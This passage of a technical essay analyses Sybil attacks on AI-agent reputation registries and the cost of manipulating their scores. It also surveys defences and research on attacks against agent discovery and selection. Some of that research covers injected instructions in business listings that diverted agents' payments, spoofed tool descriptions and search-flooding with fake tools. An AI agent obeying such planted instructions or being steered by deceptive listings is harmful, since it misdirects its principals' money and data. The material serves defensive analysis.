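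Smaller shifts in the median can take fewer fakes. The median reaches *t* once more ratings are at or above *t* than below it. If *h* of the *n* honest ratings are already that high, the attacker needs more than *n* − 2*h* fakes. When seven of the 20 honest customers gave 90 or more, seven fakes move the median to 90, while a capped mean takes ten. At the very top of the scale, the capped mean is harder to move than the median, because each additional fake raises the score less as it approaches the cap.

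| Attack on an agent with 20 honest ratings averaging 85 | Fake ratings | Fees on Base | Fees on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no cap, raised to 90 | 1 | $0.0027 | $0.055 |
| Mean, capped at 100, raised to 90 | 10 | $0.027 | $0.55 |
| Mean, capped at 100, raised to 99 | 280 | $0.76 | $15.40 |
| Median raised to 90, with seven honest ratings of 90 or more | 7 | $0.019 | $0.39 |
| Median raised to 100, with no honest rating of 100 | 21 | $0.057 | $1.16 |

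These fees exclude the small transfer that each new wallet needs before it can post. Even with that transfer included, no averaging method makes the attack expensive on Base. A median limits the effect of outliers, but it fails when an attacker can buy half of the ratings for pennies.

Each agent's score depends only on the ratings of that agent, so an attacker with a small share of the network's identities can still outnumber the honest raters of one agent. In the example network, the attacker controls 25 identities, which is 20 per cent of the total and below the median's breakdown point of 50 per cent. If one of the 25 is the firm's main agent, the other 24 can all rate it. With 20 honest ratings, the fake ones make up 55 per cent of the agent's total. An analyst should therefore compare the number of fake identities with the number of honest raters per agent, rather than with the size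 of the network.

Even this assumes one rating per identity. ERC-8004 has no such limit, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Unless the scoring service limits repeat ratings, a single fake customer could carry out every attack in the table.

Chard and colleagues simulated attacks on Cairn, a reputation system that limits the effect of each rating. A single worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In one attack, slanderers gave every other agent a zero. While the slanderers were a clear minority, Cairn almost never mistook an honest agent for a bad one, but as they approached half of all agents, it misclassified nearly all the honest agents as bad. Its detection of colluding groups collapsed in the same way. Cairn did better against agents that worked well at first and then turned bad, catching 95 per cent of them within the run, but those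 agents rated others truthfully.

Cairn also halves the weight of a rating every three days, so that an agent cannot rely on an old reputation. This helps against agents that start to behave badly, but it also means that fewer fake ratings are needed to outweigh the honest ones. An agent that receives one honest rating every three days has a total honest weight of at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two new ratings. Three fake identities that each submit one new rating would therefore outweigh all the honest ratings the agent has ever received.

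### Comparing the cost with the prize

To test economic soundness, Xiong and colleagues used the x402 payments received by agents on Base as a proxy for the value at stake. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. Moving the median agent's score past 90 cost $0.0027, about 1/259 of the median total.

The true payment totals are probably higher, because the researchers had to leave out money that went to shared wallets or through escrow. However, an agent's past earnings are only a rough guide to what a better score would bring in. The manipulated agent might win no extra work, or it might win one job worth far more than all its earlier ones. Seventy cents is also very little to gain. The study establishes that manipulation is cheap, but provides less evidence on whether it is profitable.

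In the example network, agents compete for a $200 translation job. Ten fake ratings cost $0.027 in total, so they are worth buying if they raise the chance of winning the job by more than about 1 in 7,400.

A fixed threshold such as 90 is a crude target, because an attacker who passes it gains nothing if three rivals have 95. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead define attack cost by rank, as the least an attacker must spend on new identities and payments to bring its own provider to position *k* or better in a particular buyer's list. They collected 66 million x402 payments made between March and August 2026, with a median of one cent, to estimate this cost for real markets.

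The researchers examined three simple ways to rank providers by payments instead of ratings. An attacker could defeat each for little more than transaction fees, even though payments might seem safer than ratings because they cost money.

- **Number of customers.** The attacker creates *n* wallets, and each pays the attacker's own provider. The cost is *n* fees.
- **Number of customers who share a supplier with the buyer.** Each fake wallet also makes a tiny payment to one of the buyer's existing suppliers. The cost is about 2*n* fees.
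- **Amount spent by such customers.** One fake wallet makes a tiny payment to the shared supplier and a large one to the attacker's provider. The cost is about two fees, however large the second payment is.

All three have the same weakness. A payment of *w* dollars to an outsider costs the attacker *w* plus the fee, but a payment between its own wallets costs only the fee, because the attacker still has the money.

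### How far to trust the Sybil figures

Every blockchain wallet needs currency to pay its first fees, and the transfer that supplies it is public. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the one that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding traced back to the same wallet as a possible coordinated campaign, even if they were on different blockchains.

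Shared funding is limited evidence that wallets belong to the same person, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but an exchange often pays out from an ordinary account, which this rule would not exclude. Tracing the funding back through several wallets increases the chance of a false link. The method can also miss real attackers, such as one who funds each wallet from a different exchange. Zhang and colleagues call the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is fairer than calling them proven Sybils.

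The reviewers' behaviour is more convincing evidence. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then went silent. They are very unlikely to have belonged to 80 separate customers. On BSC, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, roughly three quarters of the chain's total. BSC's very high share of flagged feedback therefore comes mostly from one group of wallets that was almost certainly under common control.

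That group's motive is less clear. Nearly three quarters of its ratings were 70, an odd score to give if the aim was to promote an agent. When the researchers removed flagged feedback from agents that also had other reviews, median scores fell by 11.0 points on Ethereum, so the flagged reviews had been inflating them, but rose by 9.1 points on BSC. The BSC reviewers may have been suppressing rivals, or one company may have been running an automatic rating service that gave modest marks, but in either case one party's ratings appeared to come from 20 customers.

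The targets also differed between chains. On Ethereum, flagged reviews reached 81 per cent of rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26.4 per cent of all rated agents. That focus would make sense for an attacker who wanted customers. On Base, flagged reviews reached nearly every kind of agent, including 98.5 per cent of rated agents with no registration file. Nobody can hire an agent that lists no service, so much of the activity on Base looks like automated mass posting that wasn't aimed at any particular buyer.

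TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) gives a later count from a company that sells reputation checks. By 28 July, Base had 374,082 feedback records, and 75.1 per cent of them concerned a single agent, rated by 62 addresses. But when the company ran its own Sybil filter on a sample of 150 agents, it flagged only 8.8 per cent. The company says this is far below the earlier study's 92.6 per cent because its sample represents the typical agent, whereas the earlier figure counts records and so reflects a few enormous operations.

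This explanation is incomplete, because Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent and found flagged feedback on 96.2 per cent of rated agents on Base. Some of the difference must come from the filters or from changes in the registry between May and July. Both counts support the conclusion that a few parties produce much of the feedback, but the exact share of fake reviewers on Base is uncertain.

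Neither count shows that anyone lost money. Xiong and colleagues leave that question to future research, and no one has yet shown that a manipulated ERC-8004 score led a customer to hire a worse agent, possibly because few agents consult the registry. OB-David found that agents on Ethereum rarely rate one another, although a reader replied that much of their activity may happen off the blockchain and so be missing from the data.

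### Who should compute the score

ERC-8004's designers would say that the study tests something they never offered. In the Ethereum draft of August 2025, they already expected scoring to happen off the blockchain. In the Ethereum discussion thread, a participant explaining the design wrote that people would always combine several ratings and weigh them by each reviewer's own standing. Combining and weighing ratings this way is hard to do on a blockchain. Another contributor opposed building a compulsory deposit into the standard, because one scheme would not suit every use. The current specification warns against averaging ratings from all reviewers and requires callers to choose which reviewers to count.

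Outside services have begun to filter and weight reviews. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes an explorer that ignores values outside 0 to 100, counts distinct reviewers, and gives less weight to wallets with little history. TrustAgent counts all wallets with the same first funder as one vote, and returns no score when it has too little data. Competing services can also change their rules faster than a shared standard can, which helps against an attacker who adapts.

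The designers' argument holds only if each agent has enough independent ratings to combine. On all three chains, one more rating could carry the median agent past the threshold, so a single rating often decides the result. Xiong and colleagues add that outside services work from the same unreliable records, and that the reviewer reputation system the designers expected does not yet exist. After filtering, an honest service would have to return "unknown" for most rated agents on Base. That is more useful to the furniture shop than a false score of 95, but it does not help the shop choose a translator.

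Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- Define one test of whether a registered agent is live, and hide the others from search.
- Give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction, and have the contract enforce the range.
- Offer a default score based on a median or trimmed mean (a mean that leaves out the extremes), with a limit on each reviewer's influence and more weight for agents with many evidence-backed reviewers.
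- Require every rating to refer to a verified payment or task, or at least mark those that do not.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

The researchers have not built or tested these changes, but the arithmetic gives some idea of what each would achieve. Fixed ranges would prevent an attacker from distorting the score with a single huge rating. A median with a limit per reviewer would force the attacker to use more wallets, but these would cost only cents. Verified payments would keep out reviewers who had never dealt with the agent, but as the analysis by Ramji and colleagues implies, an attacker's fake customers can pay the attacker's own agent and lose only the fees. Only the last two changes, deposits and [limits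 on how many identities count](#), directly affect the price of influence.

Suppose each fake identity had a price, and the attacker needed 21 of them to control the median and win the $200 job. The attack would lose money only if each identity cost more than $9.52. But the attacker can reuse identities. If the same 21 won ten such jobs before anyone removed them, each would have to cost more than about $95 for the attack to lose money.

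## Making identities costly: defences against Sybil attacks

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the paper that gave the attack its name, argues that agents in a large network can practically never tell which identities belong to separate parties unless an authority they trust vouches for them. If they could, the network would not need to make identities hard to obtain. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) says these networks are still vulnerable because they lack admission control and any trusted authority.

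### Why agents cannot count one another

Douceur assumes, in the defenders' favour, that every message arrives, encryption holds, and nobody can flood the network with traffic. An agent can learn about a stranger from an authority, from its own tests, or from other agents that vouch for the stranger. Douceur removes the authority and shows how an attacker gets past the tests and the vouching.

A test can show that two identities are separate only if it requires something that one party could not do alone. A registry might ask every identity to solve a puzzle at the same time, each puzzle taking a small computer a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ members. In the example network, an attacker with 25 times the computing power of the smallest honest firm could get all 25 identities through.

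All identities would have to take the computing test in the same minute. If the registry tested newcomers as they arrived, an attacker could use the same computer to pass the test for one identity after another, without limit. A storage test avoids this because the tester can keep asking each identity for random excerpts of the data it is supposed to hold. But honest members then have to give up most of their disk space for as long as they belong.

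Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose agents accept any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. An attacker with *q* accepted identities can then vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker gains if honest agents run their tests at different times, because it can divide the agents into groups of *q* and pass the test once with each group, using a different identity each time. With 100 honest agents and ten vouchers required, an attacker with the resources for one identity gets ten. A system designed to tolerate a third of its identities being false would then tolerate at most one hostile participant in 30.

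Without an authority, identity tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions neither justifiable nor achievable in a large system. Equal resources are even less realistic for AI agents, since anyone can rent computing power by the minute.

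Some systems that appear to have no authority rely on a hidden one. CFS, an early storage network, identified each computer partly by its internet address, so it relied on ICANN, which oversees address allocation. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would undermine CFS's defence against Sybil attacks without any change to CFS itself. Agent reputation services have similar dependencies. For example, TrustAgent's rule of one vote per first funder works only while new funders are hard to find, which depends partly on how carefully cryptocurrency exchanges check their customers.

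### Scores that depend on who is asking

If a network cannot keep extra identities out, it can still try to make them useless. A scoring rule is Sybilproof if an attacker cannot use extra identities to catch up with anyone who ranked higher. A symmetric rule computes scores only from the pattern of who rated whom, regardless of which agent is which. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule is Sybilproof, leaving aside trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score.

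A copying attack shows why. The attacker registers a fake counterpart for every agent in the network and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals do. Because the two sets of ratings are identical, a symmetric rule has to give each fake the same score as its original. The fake version of the best translator therefore ties with the real one without having translated anything. In the example network this would take about 100 fake agents instead of 25, but the registry sets no limit. The plain averages and medians of the previous section are all symmetric rules, so the theorem applies to any refinement of them.

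Copying the network doesn't work when trust scores are calculated outward from the agent asking for them. The furniture shop has dealt with some of the real agents and none of the fake ones. If trust can reach a stranger only along a chain that begins with the shop, none reaches the fake half. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of rules based on such paths and flows, and give conditions under which they are Sybilproof.

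One such rule, maximum flow, treats each agent's trust in another as a pipe with a fixed capacity and scores a stranger by how much trust could flow to it from the asker. Suppose the shop trusts its accountant's agent with a capacity of 10, and that agent trusts the attacker's main agent with a capacity of 4. If this is the only route to the attacker, none of its identities can score more than 4, however much they trust one another.

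But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that each of the attacker's 25 identities can score 4, for a combined score of 100. A shop is vulnerable to this if it spreads work across every translator above a threshold, but not if it hires only the highest scorer. Stannat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which compares everything the attacker's identities gain with the honest work the attacker had to contribute. They call an attack "strongly beneficial" if the ratio of gain to work grows without limit as identities multiply, and maximum flow fails the test because it allows such attacks.

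Under this definition, an earlier result no longer holds. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes argued that any rule with three reasonable properties lets an attacker obtain unlimited work without contributing any. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof had left out work the attacker does at the start, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The replacement theorems still rule out many designs, but they allow rules under which an attacker must contribute unlimited work to obtain unlimited work.

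### EigenTrust with and without trusted peers

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes the best-known scoring method of this kind, designed for file sharing.

1. Agent *i* counts its good dealings with agent *j* and subtracts the bad ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ.
2. It replaces negative totals with zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that its trust in all the others, *c*ᵢⱼ, adds up to one. Without this step, a liar could hand out as much trust as it liked.
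3. It asks the agents it trusts for their own trust values and weights each answer by its trust in the agent that gave it. The trust of *i* in *k* becomes the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼₖ over all *j*.
4. It repeats this with friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing.
5. In every round, a fraction *a* of all trust goes back to a list of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders.

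In matrix form, the final scores satisfy

*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*′*t* + *ap*,

where *t* lists the scores, *C*′ is the table of *c* values with its rows and columns swapped, and *p* divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted peers. One can picture a visitor who usually follows the trust of the agent it is visiting, but with probability *a* jumps back to a pre-trusted peer. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends there.

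Suppose a network has two honest agents, A and B, and two Sybils, X and Y. All four start with equal weight, and *a* is zero. A places all its trust in B. B places 90 per cent in A and 10 per cent in X, because X once did a good job for it. X and Y trust only each other, so the honest pair loses a tenth of its weight every two rounds and gets none of it back. The Sybils' share rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent after two rounds, 83 per cent after 20 and more than 99 per cent after 100.

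With *a* set to 0.2, the table shows the Sybils' final share of all trust for a small and a large ring, under two ways of returning that fifth.

| Where the returned trust goes | Ring of 2 Sybils | Ring of 25 Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to every identity | 58% | 94% |
| Only to A | 15% | 15% |

In the top row, each new Sybil gets a share of the returned trust just by existing. In the bottom row, trust enters the ring only from B, so the ring would get nothing if B had never trusted X. If *R* is the ring's total, then *R* = 0.8(*R* + 0.1*t*_B), which gives *R* = 0.4*t*_B. Since B's score is 0.377, the ring gets 0.151, whether it has two members or 25.

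The outcome depends heavily on which peers are trusted. If the returned trust went to X instead of A, the ring would get all the trust in the network. Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious group, suggest choosing very few, and leave how to choose them to later research. Stannat and colleagues conclude that EigenTrust is not fully distributed.

In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test EigenTrust on agents facing a colluding group. The attack succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time when agents chose their suppliers at random, and 3.9 per cent when EigenTrust started from trusted peers. When EigenTrust returned trust equally to everyone, the attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time, which was worse than having no reputation system.

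Kamvar and colleagues report that their original version greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70 per cent of peers colluded. That result depends on peers computing the scores correctly. They note that a group with more than 40 per cent of the network could corrupt the majority vote that settles each score, and they suggest charging for entry to stop an attacker from reaching that size.

### What it takes to raise the price

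In the earlier example of a $200 job, the fraud is unprofitable only if each of the 21 fake identities costs the attacker more than $9.52.

A deposit can achieve this at little cost to honest agents, because they get it back. If the network catches the fraud and takes the deposits one time in four, each deposit has to exceed $38.10. An honest agent that could otherwise earn 5 per cent interest on that money loses about $1.90 a year. Reusing the identities does not help the attacker much, because every new fraud puts the deposits at risk again. A one-off registration fee, by contrast, costs the attacker less per fraud each time the identities are reused.

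Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the agent that does the work. The part of its deposit that the network can take must at least equal the most the agent could gain from one fraud. If the network can take half the deposit, a $200 job needs a deposit of at least $400. The weakness is that someone has to decide when to take the money, and that is harder for a poor translation, which is a matter of opinion, than for a payment to the wrong account, which is easy to prove.

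Proof of payment is cheaper to check, but it does not stop fake customers from paying the attacker's own agent. A large enough commission would make such payments expensive. At 5 per cent, each fake customer would have to spend about $190 before it cost the attacker $9.52, so the network would need to ignore ratings from customers who had spent less. The shop would pay the same commission on every honest job. In markets where the typical payment is one cent, a $190 threshold would exclude nearly everyone.

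Limits per principal address the problem more directly. If the translation firm's 24 spare identities share one vote, a single rating of 100 added to 20 honest ratings averaging 85 raises the mean only to 85.7. A sensible limit lets a principal run as many agents as it likes, but gives them one shared vote and one shared record of misconduct. A rule of "one person, one identity" does not suit agents, because a business may have good reasons to run separate agents for sales, purchasing and support, and owners on Moltbook have dozens each. The network still has to know who the principal is, and a firm can set up subsidiaries that look independent.

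Social-graph methods use the links between users, rather than their names, to detect fake identities. They assume that an attacker can create any number of links among its own identities but must deceive a real person for each link to an honest one. Short random walks from honest users rarely cross those few links, so the walks tend to meet one another and seldom end among the fakes. This guarantees a limit on the number of fakes accepted per link to an honest user. SybilLimit, a method from 2008, lets in roughly 10 to 30 fake votes per link in a network of a million users, and a later voting scheme based on maximum flow reduced this to about one. An attacker that had deceived five honest agents would get 50 to 150 votes under SybilLimit and about five under the later scheme.

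These bounds depend on links being hard to obtain, which is doubtful for agents. The calendar deception by Chugh and colleagues suggests that an agent's trust may be far easier to win than a person's friendship. The bounds also depend on honest agents being well connected. About a tenth of the agents in the Pilot Protocol study were unconnected, and a social-graph method would shut them out along with any fakes.

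Proof of personhood gives each human one credential without necessarily recording a name. World ID, for instance, derives a unique code from an image of a person's irises. An agent could carry a credential derived from its owner's. An attacker would then have to pay people for the use of their credentials. If some would rent theirs out for $5, then 21 would cost $105, and the $200 job would still be worth stealing. Proof of personhood also suits businesses poorly, because a business isn't a person. The furniture shop's owner would have to put a personal credential behind the shop's agent.

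Credentials that tie an agent to an accountable party suit businesses better. Ramil and colleagues propose the ABCD framework, which has four layers: a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic identifier, and a signed delegation from a human accountable for the agent. The framework assumes that valid identifiers cost attackers almost nothing, so any limit on Sybils has to come from the other layers. Its behaviour checks address a different attack, in which an owner swaps the model behind a trusted identity. Ramil and colleagues argue that designs in which an outside issuer certifies the model would miss this swap if an attacker had compromised the issuer.

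Accountability deters only an owner who has something to lose. A shell company with an empty bank account can sign a valid delegation, and the shop in Lisbon may find it impractical to sue in another country over $200.

### What researchers have tested on agents

Several recent designs combine these methods, but the evidence for them varies widely. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) offers a proposal and a worked scenario, but no experiment. The proposed system would keep a separate record for each type of work an agent does, and give more weight to results that were harder to fake. In the scenario, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate in automated tests. Another has completed only 30 security audits, with 85 per cent passing expert review. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, a single overall score would probably favour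 the debugger, while separate records favour the auditor. The open problems listed in the paper include collusion between agents and the verifiers who approve their work.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea in simulation. Their system, MG-EigenTrust, keeps a separate EigenTrust score for each topic and lets some reputation carry over between related topics. It gives starting weight to agents with deposits and consistent records elsewhere, rather than to a fixed list of trusted peers. The simulation had 100 agents and five topics. Attackers earned good scores in code generation, partly by praising one another, and then moved to security review, where they did bad work. The last column shows the attackers' profit as a percentage of what the attack cost them.

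| Method | Attack success | Attacker's return |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.8% | +335% |
| One EigenTrust score for all topics | 37.6% | +652% |
| A separate EigenTrust score per topic | 21.6% | +332% |
| MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% | −80% |
| MG-EigenTrust without loss of deposits | 33.3% | +566% |

The single score did worse than random choice because attackers could use a reputation from one topic in another. Separate scores removed that advantage but did no better than chance. Almost all of MG-EigenTrust's success came from taking the attackers' deposits. Removing either the rule that compares topics or the check for inconsistent behaviour made almost no difference. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the two topics in this attack were closely related, and that an attack moving between distant topics would be a better test.

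The simulation assumed that bad work produces reliable proof. When only a quarter of bad jobs did so, the attack succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time and earned a profit of about 9 per cent. When half did, it lost money. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55 per cent. Few honest firms would put down $400 on those terms, so the penalties are unusable with real deposits until someone recalibrates the system.

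The same researchers built a prototype of Binding Agent ID, which links an agent's code and configuration to a responsible user who has passed an identity check. An agent can prove, without revealing its code, that it is running the registered version. Generating a proof took 39 to 48 seconds in one set of tests, and up to 190 seconds when the data to be proved grew to 16 kilobytes. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Generating proofs is practical for audits and disputes, but too slow for every message. The tests measured speed, not whether an attacker could pass the identity check 25 times.

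Cairn, an evidence-backed rating service from Chard and colleagues, asks each reviewer for a written reason and a judgement of how strong the evidence is. In a trial, the researchers had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. A second model checked a sample and largely agreed (correlation 0.85). The ratings were almost unrelated to the agents' popularity on the site, so they captured something that votes did not. But the researchers' own model wrote all the reviews. An attacker with a language model can write equally plausible reasons for fake ratings, and Chard and colleagues describe Sybil attacks as a fundamental threat.

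### What honest participants pay

All these barriers also hinder honest newcomers. Refusing to deal with unproven agents may even protect bad ones. When simulated agents on Cairn hired only those above a set score and confidence, the detection of liars fell from near-perfect to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nobody could collect further evidence against suspects without hiring them. Kamvar and colleagues had their simulated peers choose a source with no reputation 10 per cent of the time, which gives newcomers a chance, including new Sybils. The shop could do the same for small jobs. If it gave one job in ten to an unproven agent, with a limit of $20, its average exposure would be at most $2 a job.

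MG-EigenTrust gives honest newcomers to a topic a higher initial score by importing their record from other topics. They started at 0.0146, against 0.0019 when each topic was scored separately. Agents new to every topic have no record to import. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits or demonstration tasks for them, but nobody has yet established the right balance.

The objection that larger deposits favour the rich is harder to answer. A well-funded attacker can afford more identities than a small shop, which is Douceur's problem of unequal resources with money in place of computing power. Lower deposits for agents with good reputations, which Zhang and colleagues also propose, help established small firms but give incumbents an advantage over new rivals. Deposits are easiest to justify when they secure a particular job and don't give wealthier owners more votes.

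Identity markets weaken every credential that an owner can lend or sell. Tying a credential to the agent's code would expose a buyer who changed the model, but not one who bought the keys and left the agent unchanged. A network can lower an identity's resale value by limiting how much its holder can gain from it before someone checks the agent's work again.

Methods that count owners reduce privacy because they need to link each owner's agents. The shop's competitors might then learn which suppliers its agents use. An issuer can reduce this risk by giving each person a different pseudonym for every network, so that the network can count owners without knowing their names. But a fraudster expelled from one network can then start afresh in the next. Chishti and colleagues add that cryptographic proofs take computing power, and that adding random noise to protect the data weakens the evidence.

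The objection about central control follows from Douceur's result, since the surest way to count owners is to let an authority do it. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a reputation system cannot be generalisable, trustless (free of any trusted party) and Sybil-resistant all at once. They choose to tolerate Sybil attacks and limit what an attacker can gain from them. An identity issuer has far less power than a controller that assigns every task, and a network could accept several issuers so that no single one could exclude a firm. But one person could then obtain an identity from each issuer unless the issuers compared records, which would make them close to a single authority.

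The shop can avoid relying on an outside authority by choosing its own trusted peers, such as a few suppliers it has met and paid. The attacker then has to win the trust of those suppliers or of agents they trust. However, the shop can only score agents connected to that circle. If nobody in it has ever hired a Polish translator, every Polish translator in the registry has a score of zero, and the shop's agent has to choose among them some other way.

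## Tracing attacks on routing and delegation

Without useful scores, the shop's agent has to choose a Polish translator from the registry's results and the claims in each listing. An attacker can control which agents the shop's agent finds before it chooses. It can also influence the choice with a listing written to appeal to a language model. Once hired, it can falsify the work, run up costs or steal documents. A defence at one of these points does little at the others. For example, an agent that compares listings perfectly will still hire the attacker if the attacker wrote every listing it sees.

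### How the risk grows with each hop

If each of the five hops has a 20 per cent chance of landing on one of the attacker's identities, a task passes through only honest agents with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If inflated scores raise the chance to 50 per cent per hop, the probability falls to 0.5⁵ = 0.03, or one task in 32. Limiting delegation to two hops would raise these probabilities to 0.64 and 0.25.

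The calculation assumes that the hops are independent, so avoiding the attacker at one hop does not change the chance of avoiding it at the next. In practice, agents that run on the same model and read the same listings will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a listing fools either every agent or none, and the task stays clean 80 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 50 per cent at the higher one.

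Dependence can also hurt the shop, because once one of the attacker's 25 agents has the task, it can pass the task to another of them, and every remaining hop may be hostile. The figure of 0.33 doesn't change, since the task has already reached a hostile agent, but the attacker gets more chances to do damage.

### Being found

An A2A agent publishes its card at a standard address on its own website, where anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Trying domains one by one is therefore a poor way to find an agent, and an agent that needs help from another it doesn't know, such as a translator, depends on a registry or a list.

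Some registries accept entries without checking who submitted them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who registers a server under a name that suggests a well-known code-hosting service, then logs every request and steals customers' access tokens. It recommends tying each server to a cryptographic key, having clients check the key before they connect, and reserving popular names. The keys stop an impostor from taking over an existing identity, but not from registering a similar name.

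Many MCP packages already have similar names because developers often add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of the product a package connects to. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6 per cent of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are probably honest, so an agent cannot treat a near-identical name as a sign of fraud.

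An agent can use the correct registry name for a server and still connect to the wrong one. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected records of all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. MCP does not alert clients that have already installed the server. Many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting provider, but an attacker who gained control of a trusted server's listing could also point it to a different host.

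An attacker can also crowd honest agents out of the search results. Many search systems convert the request and every listing into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then returns the *k* listings closest to the request. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) attacked this step with many fake tools whose descriptions were closer to likely requests than those of the honest tools. When fakes fill all *k* places, the honest tools never reach the model, and a later filter has no honest tools to choose from.

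On ToolBench, a large catalogue of tools, the attack succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time when about 1 per cent of the entries were fake. The attacker needed only a set of likely requests and its own embedding model, with no access to the search system or the honest listings. One per cent of a large catalogue can still be many entries, and the researchers assume an attacker can publish hundreds.

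The attacker in the example network has only 25 identities, but it also has far fewer rivals. If the registry returns ten results, ten well-targeted listings could fill the results for Polish contract translation, leaving the attacker 15 identities for other trades. The shop can reduce the risk by querying a second registry and always including its past suppliers among the candidates.

Attackers can also exploit rankings based on how often agents are used. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a clique of five to ten colluding agents that mostly called one another. A ranking based only on usage gave the clique more weight than any other method did. Weighting each call by how competently the agent had done the work reduced the clique's share substantially. For a translation, however, somebody would first have to judge that competence, which is the problem reputation scores were supposed to solve.

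Some proposed networks have no registry to flood. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, an agent broadcasts a short summary of its task through its peers, and interested agents reply. If the attacker controls all the peers, nobody else receives the request. This is called an eclipse attack. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026) describes one method, in which the attacker sends the victim many crafted records. These fill the table from which the victim picks its connections and push out existing entries.

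*AetherWeave* (2026), a peer-discovery protocol in which participants put down deposits, gives a surrounded node a way to notice.

1. The node asks a peer for records of other participants and sends random seeds with the request.
2. A calculation that anyone can repeat uses the seeds to determine which records belong in the answer.
3. The node discards any record that does not belong, so a hostile peer cannot pad the answer with extra identities. It can only leave honest ones out.
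4. The node counts the new records it has received and warns its operator if the count is well below what a healthy network would supply.

The test needs the deposits because, if identities were free, an attacker could keep generating them until enough passed the calculation to hide the gap.

### Being chosen

Small changes in wording can decide which agent a model picks, even when they don't make the agent better at its task. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) copied a flight-booking agent's A2A card, changed one field in the copy, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for 106 booking tasks. When the copy repeated the description three times, the models chose it 89.6 per cent of the time. They preferred a short name to one three times as long in 96.7 per cent of cases, and a description with a positive tone to a negative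 one in about 98 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may not share its preferences.

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, used a language model to refine the descriptions of malicious tools so that agents would choose these tools over honest ones with the same function. The descriptions contained no obvious commands, and agents chose the malicious tools 83 per cent of the time on average. On GPT-5, which the researchers had not used while refining the text, the figure reached 92 per cent. Five detectors flagged at most 4.25 per cent of the descriptions, and human participants found them less suspicious than those from other attacks.

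Both experiments above tested a single choice, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a whole market, from search to payment, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals or injected instructions.

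In these tests, published in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, although an aggressive injection diverted some of Gemini's payments. GPT-4o and two small open models (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B) often sent every payment to the business that had planted instructions. Fake awards and reviews also misled the small models.

Speed gave a business a larger advantage than any wording did. Depending on the model and market, customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never accepted the third. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted deceptive descriptions, took the first offer every time in some conditions. This does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but an attacker that always answers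 first will win jobs from better translators that take a minute longer. The shop could prevent this by having its software hold all offers until a deadline and show them to the model together.

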